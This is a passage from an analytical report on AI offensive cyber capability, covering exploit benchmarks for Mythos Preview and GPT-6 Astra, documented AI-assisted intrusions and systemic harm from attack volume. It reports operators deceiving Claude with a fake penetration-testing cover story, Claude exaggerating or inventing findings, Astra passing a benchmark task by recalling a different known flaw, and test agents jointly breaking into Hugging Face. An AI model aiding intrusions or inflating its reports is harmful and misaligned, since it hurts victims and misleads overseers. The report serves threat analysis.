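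The costs are clearest for OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, or around $500 each if there were about 40. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely but not take control of them. The run that found it cost less than $50, but the researchers point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. An attacker who wanted that flaw might have had to pay for most of the thousand. A similar search of FFmpeg, a widely used video program that researchers had already tested very heavily, cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw along with many others.

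The amount of human help varied by target. In FreeBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider full control of certain servers, with no human help after the first request. An outside company had got the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. In several browsers, Mythos Preview found and linked flaws by itself, and researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more serious. It also found a flaw in the kind of program cloud companies use to keep customers' virtual machines separate, but couldn't produce a working exploit for it.

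Mythos Preview improved on the previous model, Opus 4.6, much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times with the same flaws.

#### How many of the findings are real

By late May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scans produced 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those serious ones. They found that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. The model's severity ratings were less accurate than in the first results in April, when human checkers agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of 198 reports. Anthropic also reported that its roughly 50 partner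 organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared these claims with Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the scheme began. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and two as duplicates. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, doubted Anthropic's claim that more than nine in ten findings were real because so many had been withdrawn.

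The ledger doesn't settle the question. Withdrawn and duplicate findings make up 9% of it, about what we would expect from Anthropic's rate. They also make up 55% of the findings that have reached an outcome, but that share should fall as more fixes arrive, because withdrawing a report is probably quicker than fixing a flaw. The evidence on severity is more damaging. Among flaws with both ratings, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. A count of serious zero-days based on the model's ratings should probably be halved, which would still leave thousands.

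Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, denies in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. He may be right about finding flaws, since Anthropic accepts that many generally available models can already find large numbers of them. There is better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead in exploiting them. On ExploitBench, it gained full control of V8 for 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so for any of them in the same set-up. Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, but the benchmark's creators checked the results.

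### Why novelty is hard to test

Benchmarks of known flaws get weaker with every model because the flaws, their patches and sometimes complete exploits are on the internet, where the training data comes from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an example. In one ExploitBench task, Astra received the description and patch of a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw from 2024, which was also present in the old version of the software, and used that one to gain control. The benchmark counted this as a success. Building a working exploit took skill, but the result is little evidence of whether Astra could have found either flaw by itself.

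Testing a model on flaws that nobody knows about ensures that it isn't recalling them from its training data, which is one of Carlini and colleagues' reasons for using zero-days as a test. But there is no list of the flaws it should find, so if a model finds nothing in a program, it may be a poor hacker or the program may have no flaw within its reach. A success is hard to compare with another model's, because it depends on the choice of program, the researchers' set-up and luck. Nobody can fairly repeat the test either, since the maker patches the flaw and the report becomes training data for later models. Some claims are also difficult to confirm. Software tools can detect almost perfectly when a program misuses its memory, but a login page that lets the wrong person in is doing what its code tells it to, so a person has to judge whether that was a mistake.

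Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that tries to keep the realism of live discovery while making it repeatable. Models attack real phones, databases, browsers and other current products with their normal defences in place wherever the test allows. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints about where to look. For each challenge, it fixes the following before the run:

- the environment, meaning the exact system and its version;
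- the objective, such as reading a protected file;
- the configuration, meaning the access, tools, information and budget the model starts with.

As in a capture-the-flag challenge, the model proves success by recovering a hidden value. Irregular also records partial progress. For instance, it installs an app with a distinctive name on a phone and gives the model access only to the phone's browser. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably obtained information that the browser should not have revealed.

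Because nobody knows the solution, Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge is, using factors such as the amount of earlier security testing and the strength of the defences. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. It compares models only on the same version of the benchmark at the same time, since a flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September.

The published scores suggest that the difficulty predictions are rough. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which should not happen if the labels are accurate. Irregular warns that single predictions can be wrong and recommends judging a model by the whole set. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges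 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some challenges use older versions with known flaws, so this total does not measure discovery alone.

### The evidence behind Astra's critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level. The announcement relied on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments, and gave no scores. This was a weaker claim than saying Astra had reached that level, but it led OpenAI to tighten its security and pause internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the critical level.

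Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated the score, so it built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, too late for Astra to have learned them. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 39.0% on the newer flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%. Memory may explain much of Astra's drop from 100%, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and OpenAI seems to have scored the two sets differently. While working on the newer set, Astra found and used two zero-days that OpenAI hadn't known were there. In another internal test, on 22 pieces of software like those OpenAI uses to contain its models, Astra broke 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days.

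The most important evidence came from two long trials on widely used, hardened products, a browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts monitored safety and checked the results, but could not give Astra ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, internet access and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. It broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the test version lacked some of the protections real users have, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control in less than 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the products' names because some users may not have installed the patches.

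Irregular's results were less dramatic. Astra found zero-days in browsers, phones and databases, but did not succeed against any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven Elite challenges. In Irregular's browser example, the sandbox was switched off, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape it. The seven failures are fairly weak evidence of a limit on Astra's ability, because a model with a one-in-ten chance of solving each Elite challenge would fail all seven nearly half the time.

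The first condition for a critical rating requires working zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI described full success against two hardened products. Irregular's findings add several more targets, though not fully hardened ones. Whether this amounts to "many" is a judgement call, and OpenAI was probably being cautious. It treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since a longer search or better instructions might achieve more. None of the published tests required a new strategy, so Astra's rating is based on finding zero-days in hardened systems and is almost no evidence about new classes of attack.

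### When new flaws become cheap

These results strengthen the objection that AI merely lowers the price of an existing service. If anyone can get a zero-day in a hardened system for a few thousand dollars of computing, then a threshold on novelty is in effect a threshold on price. Suppose an exploit costs $2 million from a broker and earns a criminal $10,000 per victim, so the criminal needs 200 victims to break even. If a model produces the same exploit for $20,000, two victims are enough, although the flaw and the attack are identical. Prices are also still changing. OpenAI reports an estimate by Irregular that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming both models charged the same per token.

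Similarly, Irregular doesn't treat difficulty as a fixed property of a target. An attack that once needed Elite ability can become routine when the right tools and techniques spread, so a criterion based on what is "out of reach" would cover a different set of attacks each year.

For flaws of known types, the objection is largely right, because human experts could already find them. But the victim of a zero-day has no patch to install, whatever the attacker paid. A zero-day and an n-day could each cost an attacker $500 and leave defenders with very different options, so a rule based only on cost would miss that difference. Cheap discovery also helps software makers, who can search their own code first. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. This benefit is limited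 by how fast people can repair the flaws, and Anthropic says that some volunteer maintainers have asked it to slow down its reports.

The objection applies less well to new classes of attack. A software maker can pay for a model to look for every known type of mistake, but it can't order a search for a type that nobody has described. An attacker can't buy a new class of attack at a predictable price either, so there is no baseline for measuring a tenfold saving. Cost still has some influence, because spending more on research probably makes such a discovery more likely, and a model could try many unusual ideas that a person would never have time for.

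So far, there have been few cases to which this distinction applies. Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, which programmers have understood for decades, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has claimed that its model discovered a new class of flaw. The closest case is the V8 exploit, but experts had thought of its method first. A novelty criterion that covered only new classes would be easy to distinguish from a cost criterion, but on the public evidence neither Mythos Preview nor Astra would have met it. Including zero-days in hardened systems gives an earlier warning, but the boundary then moves whenever finding them gets cheaper.

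## AI-assisted attacks on real targets: cheaper, new or both

Criminals, spies and activists have used AI against real organisations, and the companies that investigated have published enough detail to judge the cases against the two criteria. Most of the attackers used familiar techniques on more victims than they could otherwise have handled. A few also exploited previously unreported flaws.

### Familiar attacks on more victims

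According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), a criminal Anthropic calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and disguised hacking tools so that security software wouldn't recognise them. The criminal threatened to publish the data Claude had copied, but didn't lock any files.

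Claude also read the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote ransom notes that mentioned the victim's finances, staff numbers and legal risks. This is close to the tailored extortion that Carlini and colleagues had tested on the Enron emails, so AI probably made each victim more valuable to the attacker as well as cheaper to reach. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and Anthropic mentions that some were higher. Seventeen payments in that range would total between $1.3 million and $8.5 million, but Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid.

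Amazon's security team found a campaign that looks more like the invented attack on 5,000 firms. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reports that a Russian-speaking criminal, or a very small group, broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, or about 15 a day. (A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet.) The attacker tried common passwords on devices that had their management page open to the internet and no second login check, and exploited no flaw in the firewalls. At least two commercial AI services helped write the tools, plan the attacks and suggest commands.

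Amazon rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard hacking tools but couldn't adapt an exploit or work out why one had failed, and usually left well-defended networks for easier ones. The attacker still copied complete password databases from several organisations and targeted their backup servers, a common step before ransomware. Amazon reported no ransomware or ransom payments. It judged that a campaign this large would once have needed a bigger and more skilled team. That is plausible for the work inside the networks but less so for the break-ins, since simple programs have long been able to try common passwords on thousands of devices.

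It is also hard to judge how much AI contributed to some of the largest thefts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including several by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to leak it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. But ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and one operator found many of the stolen logins by running an ordinary scanning program over 1.8 million Android apps. Some of these thefts would probably have happened without AI, only more slowly.

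By November 2026 at least one attacker had fully automated the exploitation of known flaws. Google's analysts found a system called exploit_agent on a server its operator had left open to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The system compares popular web programs before and after a security update, looks for the flaw the update fixed, then writes and runs an exploit. Its operator seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server held stolen data, but Google gave no number of victims, and a note in the files described the system as a pilot.

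Google also cited attacks on PaperCut, a print-management program, in August 2026. Soon after two flaws in it became public, an attacker hit hundreds of organisations and took over administrator accounts within minutes of getting in, according to Infobae's *Google detectó hackers que usan IA para fabricar ataques* (2026). The security firm GreyNoise thought the attacker had probably used AI to build the exploits and list the targets. Other attackers had already used the same flaws as zero-days, so this campaign imitated earlier attacks.

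### Espionage with fewer operators

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, designated GTG-1002, and confirms a handful of successful break-ins. The operators persuaded Claude to help by claiming to be security staff testing their clients' defences. They chose the targets and approved steps such as moving from scanning to attack, and Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

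If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check all of Claude's findings. Claude often exaggerated them and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The group relied overwhelmingly on free, open-source hacking tools, and most of its own programming went into connecting them to Claude. Claude found flaws in the targets and wrote exploits for them, but Anthropic described no new type of flaw or attack.

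Security researchers objected that Anthropic had published nothing they could check. Reports on cyberattacks usually list the internet addresses, domains and file fingerprints the attacker used, so that other organisations can search their own records for them, but Anthropic listed none. It also left out commands and logs, and gave no evidence for blaming China. This weakens the case as evidence for the cost criterion, because the 80% to 90% estimate is the main sign of a saving and only Anthropic can see the data behind it.

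Anthropic said in the report that it had notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations, which helps the victims but doesn't let outsiders test the claims. It was more open in September 2026, when it published addresses and domains for several newer cases. In that publication it also called the 2025 campaign "suspected" state-sponsored, which is weaker than its original wording, and didn't explain the change. None of this suggests that Anthropic made the campaign up. A company looking for good publicity would be unlikely to reveal that a false cover story had fooled its model, or that most of the attacks had failed.

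GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking espionage group in the 2026 report, used AI to weaken one of the main defences against familiar attacks. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malicious software and, if so, rewrote the software until they no longer did. An attacker normally has to spend days on new tools after a detection rule is introduced, and this group had automated most of that work. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic thinks the group is probably Midnight Blizzard, which earlier public reports had linked to the Russian state.

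### Flaws that nobody had reported

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says criminals planned to use it widely against a popular open-source tool for managing computers. The exploit let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login check. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which had long explanatory comments, a textbook layout and an invented severity score.

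The code's style is good evidence that a model wrote it but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google also argued that the flaw, an exception that a programmer had written into the login check, is a kind of mistake that language models detect and ordinary testing tools miss. That makes AI discovery more likely, but people find such mistakes too. The exploit has no known victims. Google thinks it may have prevented the attack by alerting the tool's maker, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) says the criminals' own errors probably hindered them.

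In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist used Claude to write and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and took over at least four sites with it. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether Claude or the activist found the flaw. The activist stole party donor and member records, along with about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and set up a dark web site where anyone could look up supporters of the targeted movement by name. The harm to those people is serious and hard to value in money.

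Anthropic nevertheless concluded that none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on an "entirely novel technique". This is consistent if the WordPress flaw is a new example of a known type. The flaw was a race condition, which lets an attacker act in the brief gap between two steps of a program. Programmers have dealt with race conditions for decades.

GTG-10007, a more ambitious Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, had Claude search the software of security products and network devices for flaws around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group confirmed several new flaws in a major security product on test copies. It also tried to break into the same kinds of network devices at government organisations, but Anthropic doesn't report that it ever got in using a new flaw. The group targeted about 50 organisations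 and stole student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency. Some of its break-ins began with a weak or stolen password.

The best-supported case of AI both finding and using a zero-day dates from September 2026. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) summarises Amazon's investigation of an operator linked to China. The operator gave AI agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and told them to get control of a machine. The agents ran on Cairn, a free program for directing AI agents. At one university they spent about 16 hours on a poorly secured database server and more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations, all without success. They then found an unknown flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source program for medical imaging. Within about 11 minutes of starting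 to explore the program, they could write files to its server, and they later gained full control of the machine. The operator took part in only one session, to direct the agents to other machines at a second university. Amazon believes the attacker had entered that university through the same flaw.

Amazon found the operator's copy of Cairn open on the internet, with the instructions and the agents' output still in it, so the evidence that AI found the flaw is much stronger than in the May case. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since listed the flaw among those attackers have exploited, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026). The listing supports Amazon's account of the attack but doesn't independently confirm whether a person or AI found the flaw.

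The flaw let an attacker use a specially written file name to save a file outside the folder meant for uploads. This is an old type of mistake, and a competent person could probably have found it, but they would have had to keep going through nearly a day of failure. The attacker in the firewall campaign gave up on a network as soon as it resisted. An agent's operator pays only for computing when an attempt fails, and this low cost let the agents keep trying until they found a flaw that nobody had reported, which made the attack new.

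Agents can also attack without a criminal directing them, as when many of OpenAI's test agents acted together to break into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The cases under each criterion

The last two columns of the table give the result under each criterion. Several entries are judgement calls.

| Case | Attacker | Targets | Known damage | Cost criterion | Novelty criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
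| Data extortion, 2025 (GTG-2002) | One criminal | At least 17 organisations | Stolen records; payments unknown | Yes | No |
| Espionage, September 2025 (GTG-1002) | Chinese state group, according to Anthropic | About 30, with a handful entered | Stolen data, amount unknown | Yes | No |
| Firewalls, January–February 2026 | One Russian-speaking criminal or a small group | Over 600 devices | Stolen passwords and network details | Yes | No |
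| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, 2025–26 (GTG-50014) | Several criminals | Hundreds of organisations or more, mostly through suppliers | Over a terabyte from one victim | Probably; the group was already large-scale | No |
| Russian espionage, 2025–26 (GTG-20006) | Probably a state group | More than 20 organisations | Emails, drone designs, over 300,000 identity records | Yes | No |
| Chinese exploit research, 2025–26 (GTG-10007) | Small group including students | About 50 organisations | Student and citizen records | Yes | Possibly; new flaws worked in the group's own tests |
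| Political hacking, spring 2026 (GTG-50029) | One activist | 42, with at least 14 entered | Political and donor records made searchable | Yes | Only if any zero-day counts |
| Login-check bypass, May 2026 | Criminals | None known | None known | Only as planned | Only if any zero-day counts |
| PaperCut, August 2026 | Unknown | Hundreds of organisations | Control of victims' networks | Probably; AI use is unproven | No |
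| Universities, September 2026 | Operator linked to China | At least two universities entered | Control of servers | Yes | Only if any zero-day counts |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Unknown | French websites, number unknown | Stolen data, amount unknown | Yes | No |

The novelty criterion would have missed most of these attacks, including nearly all of those with the most victims. If it covers only zero-days in hardened systems, it counts none of the successful attacks. OpenAI's December 2025 description of high capability would cover slightly more because it includes help with complex, stealthy intrusions, which seems to fit the Russian espionage. The cost criterion counts nearly every case but doesn't distinguish serious attacks from minor ones. No case comes close to meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

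The cases also fit a February 2026 prediction by Zhuo and colleagues that agents might not routinely discover zero-days but could carry out whole attacks faster than people. The university attack is an exception on zero-days, and there may be others. Zorz notes that Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to report attackers using Cairn.

### How much the reports can prove

Investigators are most certain that an attacker used AI when they can read what the attacker asked it to do. Anthropic can see this on its own service, and Amazon and Google recovered some attackers' files, but GreyNoise could only call AI use likely in the PaperCut campaign. Secondhand accounts can also introduce errors. The AI-written summary in an OECD incident database entry, *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Attack Code Used by State-Backed Hackers* (2026), attributes the May zero-day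 to groups backed by North Korea, China and Russia. Google had attributed it to criminals and discussed the state-backed groups separately. Anyone counting incidents from that database would record a state attack that Google never reported.

Public cases probably understate the use of new flaws, because careless attackers are easier to catch. The firewall attacker, the operator of exploit_agent and the operator at the universities had all left their own servers open to the internet. An intelligence agency with a new exploit for a hardened system would presumably be more careful. A Google expert quoted in Insurance Business' *Google warns* thought that other zero-days developed with AI were "probably out there".

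Selection can also favor novel cases. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, and it has described only a small fraction of such cases in detail. It called those in its 2026 report the most notable and novel it had found. If new techniques were common among the attackers it catches, they should have appeared in those cases, yet Anthropic found mostly stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. Its investigators found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable, its strongest models, so these cases are poor evidence of what an attacker could do with a model of that class.

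The companies also stand to gain if readers conclude that AI attacks are a serious threat that calls for AI defences. AWS ended its account of the firewall campaign by recommending its own security products, Anthropic used the GTG-1002 report to argue that Claude is crucial for defence, and Google's May report promoted its own AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. These incentives are a reason to doubt phrases such as "fundamental shift" more than the victim counts, which victims or police could contradict. But Google's own incident-response firm, Mandiant, wrote in March 2026 that it didn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

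The largest gap in the evidence is that no report gives an attacker's total costs or the ransoms received, so the evidence for the cost criterion consists of victim counts and hours. Even the price of computing is uncertain, because some attackers don't pay for it. GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys for AI services, and some of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates switched to their victims' keys as soon as they found them. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant saw fraudulent bills from such theft pass $100,000 in a day. A laboratory price of $5 per exploit may therefore overstate the cost to a criminal who uses someone else's account, though stealing or buying a key also takes some effort.

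Google's wider counts of exploited flaws avoid the problem of hand-picked cases. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11. If Google included zero-days in its totals, flaws that attackers began to use only after they became public rose from fewer than three a month to nearly seven. We would expect this if AI were mainly making known flaws cheaper to exploit, and Google considers that possible. But the number of newly published flaws also doubled between January and August, so attackers had far more to choose from whether or not they used AI.

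## When the volume and speed of attacks become systemic harm

None of the AI-assisted attacks that companies have reported came near OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If each firm suffered only its own loss, small attacks would need well over a million victims to reach that level. But attacks can make one another worse. Systemic harm spreads across many organisations at once, so that the total exceeds what separate incidents would cause. Ordinary attacks can cause systemic harm by overwhelming the people who deal with them, reaching victims before they have patched, or hitting software and suppliers that many organisations share.

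### Overload

A firm that finds an intruder in its network needs help from people with limited time, such as its own security staff or an outside response company. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple estimate of how long its case will take:

average time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of cases responders can close in a day, and arrivals are the new cases they receive each day. Time in the system runs from when a firm reports a case until responders close it. The table assumes a capacity of 100 cases a day.

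| New cases per day | Average time in the system | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 72 minutes | 4 |
| 95 | 4.8 hours | 19 |
| 99 | 24 hours | 99 |
| More than 100 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When cases rise from 80 to 95 a day, the work grows by 19% but each case takes four times as long. The 15 extra cases delay help for the other 80 victims. Those victims may lose another afternoon of trade, or an intruder may have time to reach their backups.

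The hypothetical attack on 5,000 small firms produced 500 break-ins in a month, or about 17 a day. If responders were already receiving 80 cases a day, the average time would rise from 72 minutes to about seven hours for everybody, including firms attacked by a different gang. The attack on the payment company caused the same $30 million loss but would add only one, much bigger case to the queue.

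The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that most cases are short and a few very long, that the responders work as a single unit on one case at a time, and that nobody gives up waiting. Real teams don't fully match these assumptions. With ten responders who each close ten cases a day, the average time from arrival to closing at 80 arrivals a day is nearly three hours, because each case takes one person 2.4 hours on average. The difference between a team like this and a single unit almost disappears close to capacity, and at 99 arrivals the average is just over a day. Attack campaigns also come in bursts, which probably makes real waits longer than the formula predicts. Responders can take urgent cases first, but the rest then wait longer.

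A burst of attacks can do harm long after it ends. If responders can handle 100 cases a day and 200 arrive each day for five days, they end up 500 cases behind. When arrivals fall back to 80 a day, they can clear only 20 old cases a day, so they need another 25 days to catch up.

Failed attacks also take up defenders' time. Security software raises an alert when something looks suspicious, and an analyst has to decide whether it matters. Irregular expects this sorting to break down first as attackers trigger more alerts, although it offers no data. The prediction is plausible, especially for AI agents, because criminals can tolerate a hundred failed attempts by an agent for each success, and each failure may take a defender a few minutes to check.

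#### Signs of overload in patching

The best figures on overload come from patching. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analysed more than a billion records of these flaws for Qualys, a security company that contributes data to Verizon's yearly breach report. The number of repairs needed, with each flaw on each machine counted once, rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Owners repaired more than in any earlier year, and the median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days. Even so, 35% were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% a year earlier. The number still open at four weeks grew from 31 million to 184 million over the four years.

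A steady median with a growing backlog suggests that teams dealt promptly with the urgent or easy machines and left the others. Some of the growth could mean only that Qualys scanned more machines. AI's role in the growth is also unclear, since the records cover 2022 to 2025 and Verizon notes in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that its data predates the latest models. Abbasi concludes that no amount of extra staff will close the gap and that firms need automated repairs, which Qualys sells.

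Verizon's own figures, from more than 13,000 organisations, show a similar trend. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's catalogue to patch in 2025, up from 11. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%.

### The race between patching and exploitation

Once a software maker publishes a patch, attackers race to write an exploit before customers install it. Speed alone can multiply the number of victims. Suppose 10,000 firms run a program and, each day, 7% of those still exposed install the patch. An attacker whose exploit is ready after 30 days finds about 1,100 exposed firms, while one whose exploit is ready after five days finds about 7,000. If agents then attack all 7,000 in the same week, the firms will also be waiting for help at the same time.

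Time to exploit is the interval between a vulnerability becoming public and its use in attacks. It is negative if the attacks come first. Mandiant reports an average, counted from the release of the patch. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, also from Help Net Security, gives an average of five days for 2023, down from 32 in Mandiant's previous analysis.

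Mandiant's Jurgen Kutscher (2026) reads the latest figure as a sign that attackers routinely strike before a patch exists, and in *M-Trends 2026* he calls the change an acceleration. But the figure is an average, which can fall even if attackers exploit patched flaws no faster than before. If attackers use five flaws ten days before the patch and five others 30 days after it, the average is ten days after the patch. If the split changes to eight and two, the average falls to two days before the patch. Zero-days made up 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 sample. All 138 had become public that year, so the sample would largely miss flaws that attackers start exploiting years later.

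VulnCheck includes those older flaws and gets a very different result. It counts from the day a flaw is published in the public CVE catalogue. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) uses that date as a stand-in for the day defenders learn of the flaw. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) found that the median time from publication to the first evidence of attacks fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, close to its 2024 level.

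The detailed counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) make the shorter median look less alarming. Attackers had used 38% of the flaws within 31 days of publication in 2025 and 39% in the first half of 2026. The median fell mainly because the share of flaws more than a year old dropped from 36% to 30%.

| Measure | Counts from | Counts to | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
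| Mandiant's average time to exploit | Release of the patch | First known attack | Minus 7 days (2025, estimated) | 63 days (2018) |
| VulnCheck's median time to exploit | Publication in the CVE catalogue | First evidence of attacks | 80 days (first half of 2026) | 120 days (2025) |
| Qualys's median repair time | Detection of the flaw | Repair of that instance | 9 days (2025) | About the same |
| Verizon's median time to full patching | Detection of the flaw | Full repair | 43 days (2025) | 32 days (2024) |

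The repair times of nine and 43 days probably differ because an organisation can fix half its machines quickly but take weeks to fix the last few. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Faster patching would still prevent many attacks. In VulnCheck's 2026 figures, attackers first used about 61% of the flaws more than a month after publication, when a patch had usually been available for weeks. Faster patching doesn't help against a zero-day until the maker releases a patch.

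Attackers have also become quicker inside networks. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) cites the security company CrowdStrike's estimate that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to another. A response team that took 72 minutes per case would be too late to stop the average intruder from spreading, even with no other cases waiting. AI doesn't explain all of this speed. Mandiant found that the median time between one gang's break-in and its handover to another gang fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first gang now installs the second gang's tools during the break-in.

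### Shared software and suppliers

Unrelated organisations often run the same programs or use the same suppliers, so one flaw can expose all of them. In a milder version of this problem in 2016, criminals used Mirai, a program that hijacked internet-connected cameras, to flood a single company with traffic, which knocked many websites that relied on it offline.

| Event | What the victims shared | Was a patch available? | Reach | Estimated loss |
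|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Microsoft Windows | Yes, for about two months | Hundreds of thousands of computers | More than $4 billion |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | A Ukrainian accounting program and Windows | Yes, for about three months | Organisations in more than 60 countries | About $10 billion |
| MOVEit, 2023 | A file-transfer program | Not when the attacks began | More than 2,700 organisations and about 95 million people | No reliable total |
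| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A security program | Not applicable, since an update caused the fault | About 8.5 million computers | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies |

WannaCry spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched. In England it disrupted at least 80 hospital trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. A researcher stopped most copies by registering a web address that the program checked for before spreading.

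NotPetya's operators, whom the US and British governments identified as Russian military, hid the malware in an update to a program that many firms in Ukraine used for their taxes. Once inside a network, it spread through the same Windows flaw and by stealing passwords, so one unpatched computer could bring down patched ones. The shipping company Maersk, which had an office in Ukraine, estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

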